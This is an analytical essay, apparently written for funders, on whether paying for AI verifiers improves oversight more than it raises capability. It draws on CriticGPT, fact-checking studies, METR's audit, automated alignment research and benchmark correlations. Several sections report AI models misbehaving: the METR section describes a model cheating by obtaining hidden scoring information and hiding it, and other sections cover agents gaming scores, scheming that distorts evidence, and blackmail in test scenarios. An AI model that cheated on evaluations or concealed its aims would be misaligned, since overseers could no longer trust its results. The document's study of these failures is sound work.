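CriticGPT is old by the standards of the field, so its error rates are weak evidence about current critics. Some of its limits depend less on the model. OpenAI notes that the answers were short, that each error could be pointed out in one place, and that people sometimes made mistakes after reading about imaginary bugs. McAleese and colleagues also never tested whether models trained on the better reviews would behave better, because the experiment was too expensive. They warn that a critic's consistent biases could make the training worse.

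Newer work studies how people and AI should divide the checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, judged against labels from high-quality human raters. Without its help, people recruited online averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when several voted on each sentence.

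The people were still useful because they were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

When the assistant showed its explanation, verdict and confidence along with the evidence, people relied on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a persuasive explanation might lead raters to defer every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Even this benefit faded as the raters gained practice, and the assistants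 that showed a verdict became harmful. A funder who judges a reviewing tool by a single session may therefore overestimate its value.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person had looked at. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences where it was confident, which people did not review. The best arrangement left about 167 errors, so the confident mistakes made up roughly three quarters of what remained. Better assistance for reviewers cannot fix these errors, because reviewers never see them. A verifier whose confidence tracked its accuracy more closely could send more of them to a person.

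Both experiments also relied on people knowing the right answer. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes the design as a kind of sandwich, in which the human raters are weaker than the AI assistant and the assistant is weaker than expert fact-checkers. The design can show whether the assistant brings ordinary people closer to expert judgment. It is harder to tell whether the assistant would help experts judge work that no human can check, because there would be no expert answer to compare with.

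### Auditing finished work

An auditor has to decide whether to believe a model's result, using the finished work and any record of how the model did it. Passing an automatic test isn't enough if the model might have cheated.

METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its usual setup (METR, 2026). In some attempts, Sol obtained hidden information about how a task would be scored instead of solving the task as intended.

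If METR counts these attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving the attempts out gives 71 hours, but the range runs from 13 to 11,400 because no usable attempts remain for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

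The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on a decision about scoring. A better cheating detector would identify dishonest attempts more reliably, but it wouldn't show whether Sol could have done those tasks honestly. To find that out, METR would need tasks where cheating doesn't work, which requires verifiers with fewer false accepts. Those tasks would also be excellent for training.

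The uncertainty matters because developers tie safety precautions to capability thresholds. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. But its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company whose model it was auditing. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

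### Judging alignment research done by AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI systems may soon do much of this research, and people will have to decide which results to trust. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith thinks automating it is both necessary and risky. If AI speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labor, the safety work may not be done in time.

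Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check has a number to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users. Ordinary empirical science is harder to check, because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But they can test an interpretation with further experiments and check the mathematical parts formally. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this group and thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of judging such work.

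The hardest kind is conceptual research, where people think and argue about a claim but never see the answer. In alignment, this includes working out which threats matter, choosing an overall strategy, and combining evidence into a case that a system is safe. People have long disagreed about such questions, so Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on their verdicts.

Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic, because research that people can check may help with research they can't. Large numbers of AI systems could run experiments on methods of scalable oversight or on when models mislead people. They could also study the inner workings of models, which would help people judge how an AI reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. People already judge colleagues this way, trusting their arguments partly because they know the colleagues are trying to get things right. Carlsmith assumes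 here that the AI systems are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal, because a scheming system could distort the evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful even if AIs aren't scheming. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but in alignment the decisive test may be the deployment of a dangerous system, when it is too late. Training on human approval could also make AI research more convincing without making it right, and leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. Their disagreement with Carlsmith is largely about how well safe experiments can replace that decisive test.

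Their other worry is about combining results. If a model is as likely as not to be scheming, and each of ten reassuring papers independently halves the odds, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and a false assumption would make them reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the chance is about 9%. A verifier that checked each paper separately could approve all ten and miss the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods, which break a question into parts, have no good way to recombine such evidence.

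*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on the kind of research that is easiest to check. It covered ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, flattery and the release of private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and checked the trained model's score. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

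For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that the training had closed:

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Here, s is the trained model's score and b is its score before training. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to raise the model's score on every benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

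The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had no information about. Most of the gains also appeared in tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

The comparison with people is less clear. For seven of the ten failures, the team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents picked the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates the agents' score. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the six human ideas closed 20%, but Anthropic also reports that the agents'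 best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

Even so, the work was cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so the same amount would buy less than seven hours of their work.

The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a somewhat stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%.

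None of this helps a developer with failures that nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to optimize without a benchmark. Some failures may be too new or too rare to have one, and others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. The held-out tests don't cover such failures, because they measured the same ten failures in other ways. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

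They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. This may be the study's most useful lesson for a funder. If agents can reduce a measured failure in two days, much of the remaining work is finding good ways to measure other failures. That can be hard in open-ended research, where Kirgis and colleagues had to rely on slow expert grading.

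### When a verifier stops being independent evidence

The main objection is that an overseer may not be able to get all these benefits from the same verifier. A passing verdict is evidence of good work only if bad work would probably have failed, and training a model to pass can make its bad work less likely to fail.

For example, suppose a verifier passes 95% of sound work and 10% of faulty work. If half the work is sound, a piece that passes is sound about 90% of the time. Now suppose training raises the pass rate for faulty work to 60% without making any more of the work sound. A piece that passes is then sound only about 61% of the time, but the overall pass rate has risen from about 53% to 78%, which looks like progress. In practice, training usually improves some of the work too, and an overseer who sees only the pass rate can't tell how much.

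The loss should be small for a proof checker, because it accepts almost no invalid proofs for a model to imitate. It could be larger for graders and critics, because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. So the objection is strongest for open-ended work.

Keeping a human reviewer in the process doesn't fully avoid the problem. OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people produce training data, so later models were meant to learn from the combined judgment of person and critic. Bowkis and colleagues' argument implies that the errors that survive such training would tend to be the ones both the person and the critic miss.

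Sol's written reasoning and behavior contained fairly open signs of cheating and of attempts to conceal it. METR found this partly reassuring, because the signs suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR attributed the openness partly to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It argues that testing a model shortly before release can't settle whether this has happened, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

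An overseer can protect some independence by keeping a verifier out of training, and a funder could make this a condition of a grant. The study by Chen and colleagues shows why the verifier has to be kept out of the choice of methods as well as the reward. In the main experiments, they used the held-out benchmark to choose among the agents' leading methods, so they treated Petri, which had played no part in the choice, as the real test of the chosen methods. When Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, however, Petri was the target. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions against it, so the 65% in that experiment is weaker evidence of good behavior than the Petri results in the main study.

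Verifiers can still be useful as rewards despite this objection. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on several different benchmarks also improved its results on tests the agents had never seen, but improving it on only one benchmark did not. Training against varied verifiers can apparently produce real improvements, as long as an overseer holds out another verifier to check them.

That other verifier also has to make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared training may share errors. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to look for cheating in it. The search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 could recognize in the work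 of other copies of itself.

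## Comparing the safety gain with the capability gain

A grant for a verifier can both improve oversight and raise capability, so a funder needs a way to weigh the two effects. Most discussions start from differential progress, which means advancing technology that reduces risk relative to technology that increases it. Nick Bostrom described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a principle for governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The principle is about relative timing, since a funder who cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to help the protection against it arrive first.

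Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful, a defensive technology works from outside it to limit the damage, and a substitute does the same job with less risk, as low-emission energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example of defensive technology. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, developed and spread methods of defensive warfare in the hope of making attacks impractical.

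A verifier can fall into any of these classes, depending on how it is used. If a developer uses it to penalize cheating during training, it is a safety technology, because it changes the AI system. If an auditor uses it to catch faulty work before anyone relies on that work, it is a defensive technology. It can also make a substitute possible, since a weak model with a good checker can do some jobs that would otherwise need a stronger and riskier model. But if a developer uses the same unmodified verifier to train a more capable model, it increases risk. A funder deciding whether to support a verifier therefore has to consider how large each effect is, as well as how to classify it.

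### A rule for a single grant

Suppose a project advances oversight by Δo and capability by Δc. Let v_o be the value of one unit of oversight and v_c the harm done by one unit of capability. The project helps if:

v_o·Δo > v_c·Δc

Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the grant. When all four quantities are positive, the rule is equivalent to Δo/Δc > v_c/v_o. A funder can therefore use the ratio Δo/Δc to judge whether a project does more good than harm, but it is a poor guide to which of two good projects is better.

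For example, suppose two grants cost $1 million each. Grant A pays for a checker for one narrow safety property, with Δo = 2 and Δc = 0.2. Grant B pays for a grader of research arguments, with Δo = 10 and Δc = 4. The ratio is 10 for A and only 2.5 for B. If v_o and v_c are both 1, however, A has a net value of 1.8 and B has a net value of 6. A funder who ranked the grants by ratio would give up more than two thirds of the available benefit. The ranking by net value also depends on v_c, while the ranking by ratio never changes:

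| Harm per unit of capability (v_c) | Net value of A | Net value of B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 6.0 | B |
| 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | A |
| 3 | 1.4 | −2.0 | A |

Ranking by ratio makes sense for a funder with plenty of money and a strict limit on side effects. With a limit of 4 units of added capability in total, such a funder could make one grant like B and gain 10 units of oversight, or twenty grants like A and gain 40. The twenty grants would cost $20 million, and the funder would have to find twenty projects as good as A. Most funders run out of money or good projects before they reach such a limit, so ranking by net value per dollar is usually better.

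Improving a verifier often increases both the safety gain and the capability gain. If a verifier turns out twice as good as planned, and this doubles both Δo and Δc, the net value doubles too, so a project that was already harmful on balance becomes more harmful. Sometimes, though, one gain grows more than the other. Since training tolerates a fair amount of random error, removing such errors may add little capability while helping an auditor who has to rely on individual verdicts.

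Nobody has a unit that measures both oversight and capability, so the rule won't produce a trustworthy number for a real grant. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. Some people who oppose verifier funding think Δo is small, others think Δc is large, and others think v_c is so high that even a small Δc is too much.

### What lost time costs

Much of v_c is the harm from lost time. If dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, people have less time to do safety research, test models and pass laws.

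A rough calculation shows how quickly lost preparation time can add up. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and a grant brings a dangerous level of capability forward by one week. The field loses 1,000 person-weeks of preparation, or about 19 person-years. If the grant paid ten people for two years, it funded 20 person-years of work, so it only roughly breaks even unless their work is better than average. If it brought the date forward by one day, the loss would be under three person-years, far less than the 20 gained. Nobody can estimate the effect of a single grant that precisely. The calculation also counts only researchers' labor, though legislators and regulators could use the extra time too.

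A July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier" drew more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight (text reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. No single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

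By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he suggested that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if that time were spent on alignment. This comes close to a direct statement about v_c because it roughly relates an amount of extra time to a reduction in risk.

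The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* also reports that OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks. A pause is better evidence than an endorsement because it costs the company money.

This evidence suggests that informed people put v_c above zero, but it doesn't give a funder a figure, and some of those people have other motives for saying so. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions marketing as one reading of Amodei's essay. The signatories also want a way to slow all companies together, which is different from wanting to avoid every small acceleration. A verifier's side effects do the most harm while companies have no effective limit on the pace of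 progress. If they agreed on one, v_c would probably fall, because more efficient training could no longer bring the dangerous date forward as much.

Delay also causes harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He also worries that holding back could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". These views fit the same rule if v_c is the harm from lost preparation time minus the benefit of having better AI sooner. For someone who thinks the benefit is larger, v_c is negative, and the capability gain is a reason to make the grant.

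Lifland (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November 2026 essay that Lifland was answering.

Even on Lifland's view, a small acceleration may do little harm. If alignment needs ten more years and only two are available, losing a week of research changes little. A week matters most when the preparations are nearly finished, or when governments need it to complete an agreement in time.

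### Whether to oversee ambitious tasks at all

People also disagree about Δo. David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, argued in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* that much of this research aims at tasks nobody should give to AI. A common example is an "AI CEO", which would make decisions that unaided people could not assess. Krueger would rather make AI systems reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge competently, and build broad agreement not to attempt the ambitious ones.

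If people should not attempt those tasks, a verifier for them has little safety value, but it would still help anyone who ignored the advice and trained an AI CEO. In the rule's terms, Δo is close to zero and Δc is not, which is why Krueger thinks scalable oversight looks mostly like capability research from this point of view.

Krueger does see some use for AI assistance on tasks that people can already judge. A developer could ask both unaided people and people with AI assistance to judge a system, and deploy it only if both groups judged it safe. The AI-assisted check could block a deployment but never approve one by itself. Krueger also considers the argument that someone else will do the research anyway, but warns against relying on it too readily.

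One commenter replied that the danger comes from how capable a model is, whatever job people give it. A deceptive system clever enough to run a company is dangerous even if nobody asks it to run one. On this view, people who worry about such systems should object to building ever larger models, and a norm against large models would be more useful than one against complex tasks. The commenter also thought that making a model of a fixed size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk of deception, presumably because people could then do the same work with a smaller model.

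The commenter also objected to Krueger's plan on the grounds that if people kept building smarter models but trained them only on feedback people could observe, the models would get better at predicting and manipulating those observations. This could lead to reward hacking or to a model that hides its aims. A verifier that checks more than appearances might then be what is missing.

Krueger answered that the two norms are compatible, because a world worried enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other. He also expected that, without reinforcement learning or something similar, developers would not get agents, meaning systems that pursue goals through their own actions, for a long time. Another commenter doubted this, because a programmer could ask a model that only answers questions for the best next action, carry it out, report the result and ask again.

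The exchange took place before RLVR became a standard way to build frontier models, which weakens the argument that the danger comes from model size. When most gains came from larger models and more data, a funder could treat a better training signal as a minor contribution. Developers now get large gains from the training signal itself. Krueger was right that the training method matters, but hardly anyone has followed his advice to keep it modest.

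A different commenter proposed that safety researchers leave general supervision to companies and work only on superhuman supervision of normative matters, such as judging what is good for people's wellbeing. The commenter argued that companies will have strong commercial reasons to find training methods that work beyond human ability. A company may have less reason to build a judge of wellbeing than a judge of code. However, judging how a decision affects people takes a great deal of general understanding, so working on normative matters doesn't guarantee a small capability gain.

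Someone else pointed out that Krueger's modest alternative has capability side effects too. Krueger expects that making AI reliable on simple tasks will require models that learn more from fewer examples, which is a major goal of capability research. On this view, almost any safety research that has much to do with machine learning will also advance capabilities somewhat. Krueger largely agreed, but still wanted researchers to do less ambitious things properly before trying to make the most ambitious ones safe.

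In a later addition to the post, Krueger said his main objection was circularity. If people trust a system because an AI assistant approved it, they need a reason to trust the assistant. If the reason is that an earlier assistant approved it, the chain has to start with a safe assistant, and Krueger thinks nobody has built one yet.

This objection applies to some verifiers much more than to others. A proof checker can start the chain because people can inspect its small kernel. A critic's objections also need little trust when a person can confirm them. If a critic flags a program for deleting the wrong file, a reviewer can run the program and check. But if the critic finds no problems, the reviewer has nothing to confirm and has to trust the critic. A funder who accepts Krueger's argument can still pay for tools that find checkable faults, but should be wary of tools that mainly approve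 work.

### The imbalance argument

The most direct argument for funding verifiers for conceptual safety work is that AI will otherwise speed up capability research more. Reinforcement learning improves a model at whatever a verifier can already score. Much capability research is easy to score, because a change either makes training cheaper or doesn't, but conceptual safety questions have no such test. Capability research could therefore accelerate while part of safety research stays at human speed. Better verifiers for conceptual work would help that part keep up.

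A verifier that can judge arguments about AI safety would also be able to judge arguments in general. A model trained to produce arguments that the verifier accepts might learn to reason better about everything, including how to build more capable AI.

An invented example helps to compare the two positions. Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years of human research away, with eight years on questions that are easy to check and two on questions that are hard to check. The safety work needed to handle it would also take ten years, with four years on easy questions and six on hard ones. AI then makes all the easy-to-check work ten times faster. A new judge makes hard-to-check work three times faster, either for safety research alone or for all research:

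| New judge | Years to dangerous capability | Years to finish safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 6.4 | Safety 3.6 years late |
| Helps only safety research | 2.8 | 2.4 | Safety 0.4 years early |
| Helps all research | 1.5 | 2.4 | Safety 0.9 years late |

Even the general judge narrows the gap, because more of the safety work depended on it, so the reply doesn't refute the imbalance argument. But the general judge also nearly halves the time until the danger arrives, and better AI reasoning doesn't make legislators and diplomats work three times faster. A funder who cares mainly about research would prefer the general judge to none, while one who is relying on laws or an international agreement might prefer none.

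A lot therefore depends on whether a judge can be narrow. The most valuable judges, those that assess conceptual arguments, seem unlikely to be. Someone who judges these arguments well can spot a hidden assumption, compare rival explanations and say what evidence would change the answer, and capability researchers need all these skills. Even if one judge stays narrow, the method for building it may apply more widely. Ye and Benton, for example, used essentially the same procedure to train models on short stories and on alignment research plans.

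Some verifiers are much narrower, such as a test for whether a model flatters its users or a program that checks whether an agent broke a rule. These are safer to fund, but they don't help much with the conceptual work that motivated the argument.

Skeptics also doubt that reasoning ability will be the main bottleneck. Models may get better at messy conceptual questions simply by getting larger, or AI companies may train them to. People would still need to know whether a model that is good at alignment research is honestly trying to do it. If establishing that trust is harder than improving reasoning, funding alignment itself may add more safety and less capability than funding judges of general reasoning.

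If a small team can make a breakthrough in judging arguments, and the breakthrough applies to general reasoning, AI companies could use it too. Funders sometimes argue that a small grant can't make a difference because these companies already spend so much on capability. A funder who also expects a small team to make the breakthrough has to show that the skill is narrow or that the companies would soon have it anyway.

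A judge can also help if nobody uses its verdicts as a training reward. If human review is what slows conceptual safety research, a judge that finds the weak step in an argument saves reviewers time. Using it only for review keeps some of the safety benefit and avoids the most direct route to a capability gain, provided that developers don't get access to it.

### What the correlations measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrust verbal arguments of this kind and try to replace them with measurement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They list grant applications among its causes, since researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

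They first built a capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results of 26 chat models into a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that no benchmark counted more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. Model i's capability score is:

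score_i = (B · PC₁)_i

This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score reflects | Correlation with capability |
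|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
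| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues classed any correlation below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

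The ETHICS result is also relevant to the proposal to supervise only normative matters. Recognizing moral considerations correlated closely with capability, but the tendency to behave well did not. A funder of normative verifiers would need to know which of the two a verifier rewards.

QuALITY and GPQA matter most here, because researchers have used both in experiments on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods developed on such questions are repackaged ways of improving general capability. They also list several verbal arguments as unreliable, including the claim that monitors, lie detectors and detectors of malicious code could do much of what scalable oversight is meant to do. Those tools check whether work or behavior is acceptable, so they are verifiers too. Even if the claim were right, it would bear more on which verifiers to fund than on whether to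 fund any.

The correlations don't establish the stronger claim about oversight methods. A model's GPQA score measures how many science questions it gets right, while an oversight experiment that uses GPQA tests whether a person with imperfect help can tell right answers from wrong ones. That score can track capability perfectly without showing how useful the help is.

These correlations also don't show that a safety project causes a capability gain. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child taller. For AI models, the common cause is the computing power used in training, rather than age. Computing power had a 91.6% correlation with QuALITY scores, higher than the capability score did.

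The findings bear more on Δo than on Δc. If a safety property improves as models grow, some of the improvement will happen without a grant, so the grant adds less. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models scale. A low correlation doesn't show that a project's capability side effects will be small, because a verifier could target a property unrelated to capability today and still provide a useful reward for general training.

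More recent studies make the correlations look less stable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined an earlier version of the same ranking as an alignment benchmark, so researchers don't agree on which tests measure capability and which measure alignment.

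Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of their two measures of capability was GPQA, which fits Ren and colleagues' view of the benchmark. One of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge, is especially relevant because it uses each model as a verifier. The model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether the behavior was unsafe.

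The link with capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored those decisions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. More capable models were apparently better at catching bad behavior but not much better at avoiding false alarms. A grant to reduce false alarms might therefore bring an improvement that greater capability alone doesn't, although these correlations can't prove it.

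R-Judge's headline metric is called F1. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of:

2π / (1 + π)

Here π is the share of records that are unsafe. With π at 52.7%, the program gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues scored, even though it can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. A funder who paid for improvements in F1 could therefore get a verifier that simply raises more alarms.

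The results also depended on which models were tested. The 0.16 correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models. Another test gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.16 among 40 models, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had changed. Wang and colleagues stress that none of their results are causal.

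To measure a causal effect, researchers have to change the training of one model and hold the rest fixed. Li and Shi came close when they trained agents with and without penalties for breaking rules. But they tested the checker only for safety, so their experiment doesn't show what another developer could gain by using the same checker to make a model more capable.

The 18-point gain in Ye and Benton's study of research plans gives a better idea of that second effect, since it is roughly how much a developer could gain on that task, as scored by the expert model. To compare this with the safety gain, a funder would also need to know how much better people judge research plans with the grader's help and whether the trained model improves at ordinary AI research.

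## What AI laboratories build without outside funding

AI companies build and buy verifiers whether or not a philanthropist pays for any, so a grant makes a difference only if it produces verifiers they would otherwise lack or get later. It is hard to tell how much they already have because the companies confirm little. Most budget figures come from reporters' unnamed sources, and many of the prices and customer counts come from firms that sell training material and have an incentive to appear successful.

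AI laboratories have a clear motive to build verifiers themselves. OpenAI says that GPT-5's reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and later training alone drove 18 months of gains. A company that improves its models this way needs a constant supply of new tasks and a way to score the models' answers.

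### OpenAI's universal verifier

In the summer of 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was relying more and more on a "universal verifier". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, this verifier automatically rates a model's responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had also reportedly used it for the model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If this is true, it weakens the case for many grants, because a company with a verifier that works across all domains doesn't need a philanthropist to pay for separate ones.

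The press described a language model that looks up sources to check another model's answers. Giving a model judge more information than the model it grades is a familiar design, and the system as described is much less impressive than its name suggests. The description omits how often the verifier accepts bad work and whether a model in training can learn to exploit it, which a funder would most want to know.

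OpenAI's researchers confirmed part of the story in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Alex Wei said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks was what first excited the team. Noam Brown said the techniques were general and that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to. So OpenAI has a general method that helps where simple checks fail. The core team was three people and the final push took about two months, though they relied on much other work at the company. The researchers did not confirm the press's account of the grader, and Brown said they probably couldn't say much about how the system used several agents at once.

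Later coverage was more doubtful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, reinforcement learning still struggled with tasks that lack clear answers, and many researchers considered the problem unsolved. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said an improved version of the model would fix only some limitations of current language models.

The Decoder also counted the olympiad as a verifiable task, while OpenAI's team had called it hard to verify. Both descriptions are reasonable, because mathematicians agree on what a valid proof is, but checking a particular proof takes skill. Readers don't agree in the same way about what makes a good short story, so success at the olympiad is weak evidence that one grader can handle everything. DeepSeek's proof verifier, published the same year, makes the mathematical part of the report easier to believe, but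 not the rest.

OpenAI still paid three former IMO medalists to grade the final proofs, and they agreed unanimously on whether each one was correct. Brown, who studied mathematics at university, and his colleague Sheryl Hsu both said the proofs were beyond their ability to grade. Researchers who cannot check their own model's work have a reason to want better verifiers, even without outside funding.

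### The market for training environments

Companies also buy verifiers as part of training environments. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site, with tasks that each have an instruction and a grader. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at suppliers and AI laboratories for an article published by the research institute Epoch AI. The article is the most useful account of this market, although most of the people it quotes are anonymous and many of them sell environments.

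The largest figure is from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic had not necessarily budgeted that amount, which covers the simulated software and the tasks as well as the graders. It is also small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, though OpenAI is a larger company than Anthropic.

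They also collected prices:

| What a laboratory buys | Reported price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter | People at suppliers and a newer laboratory |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
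| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders of suppliers |

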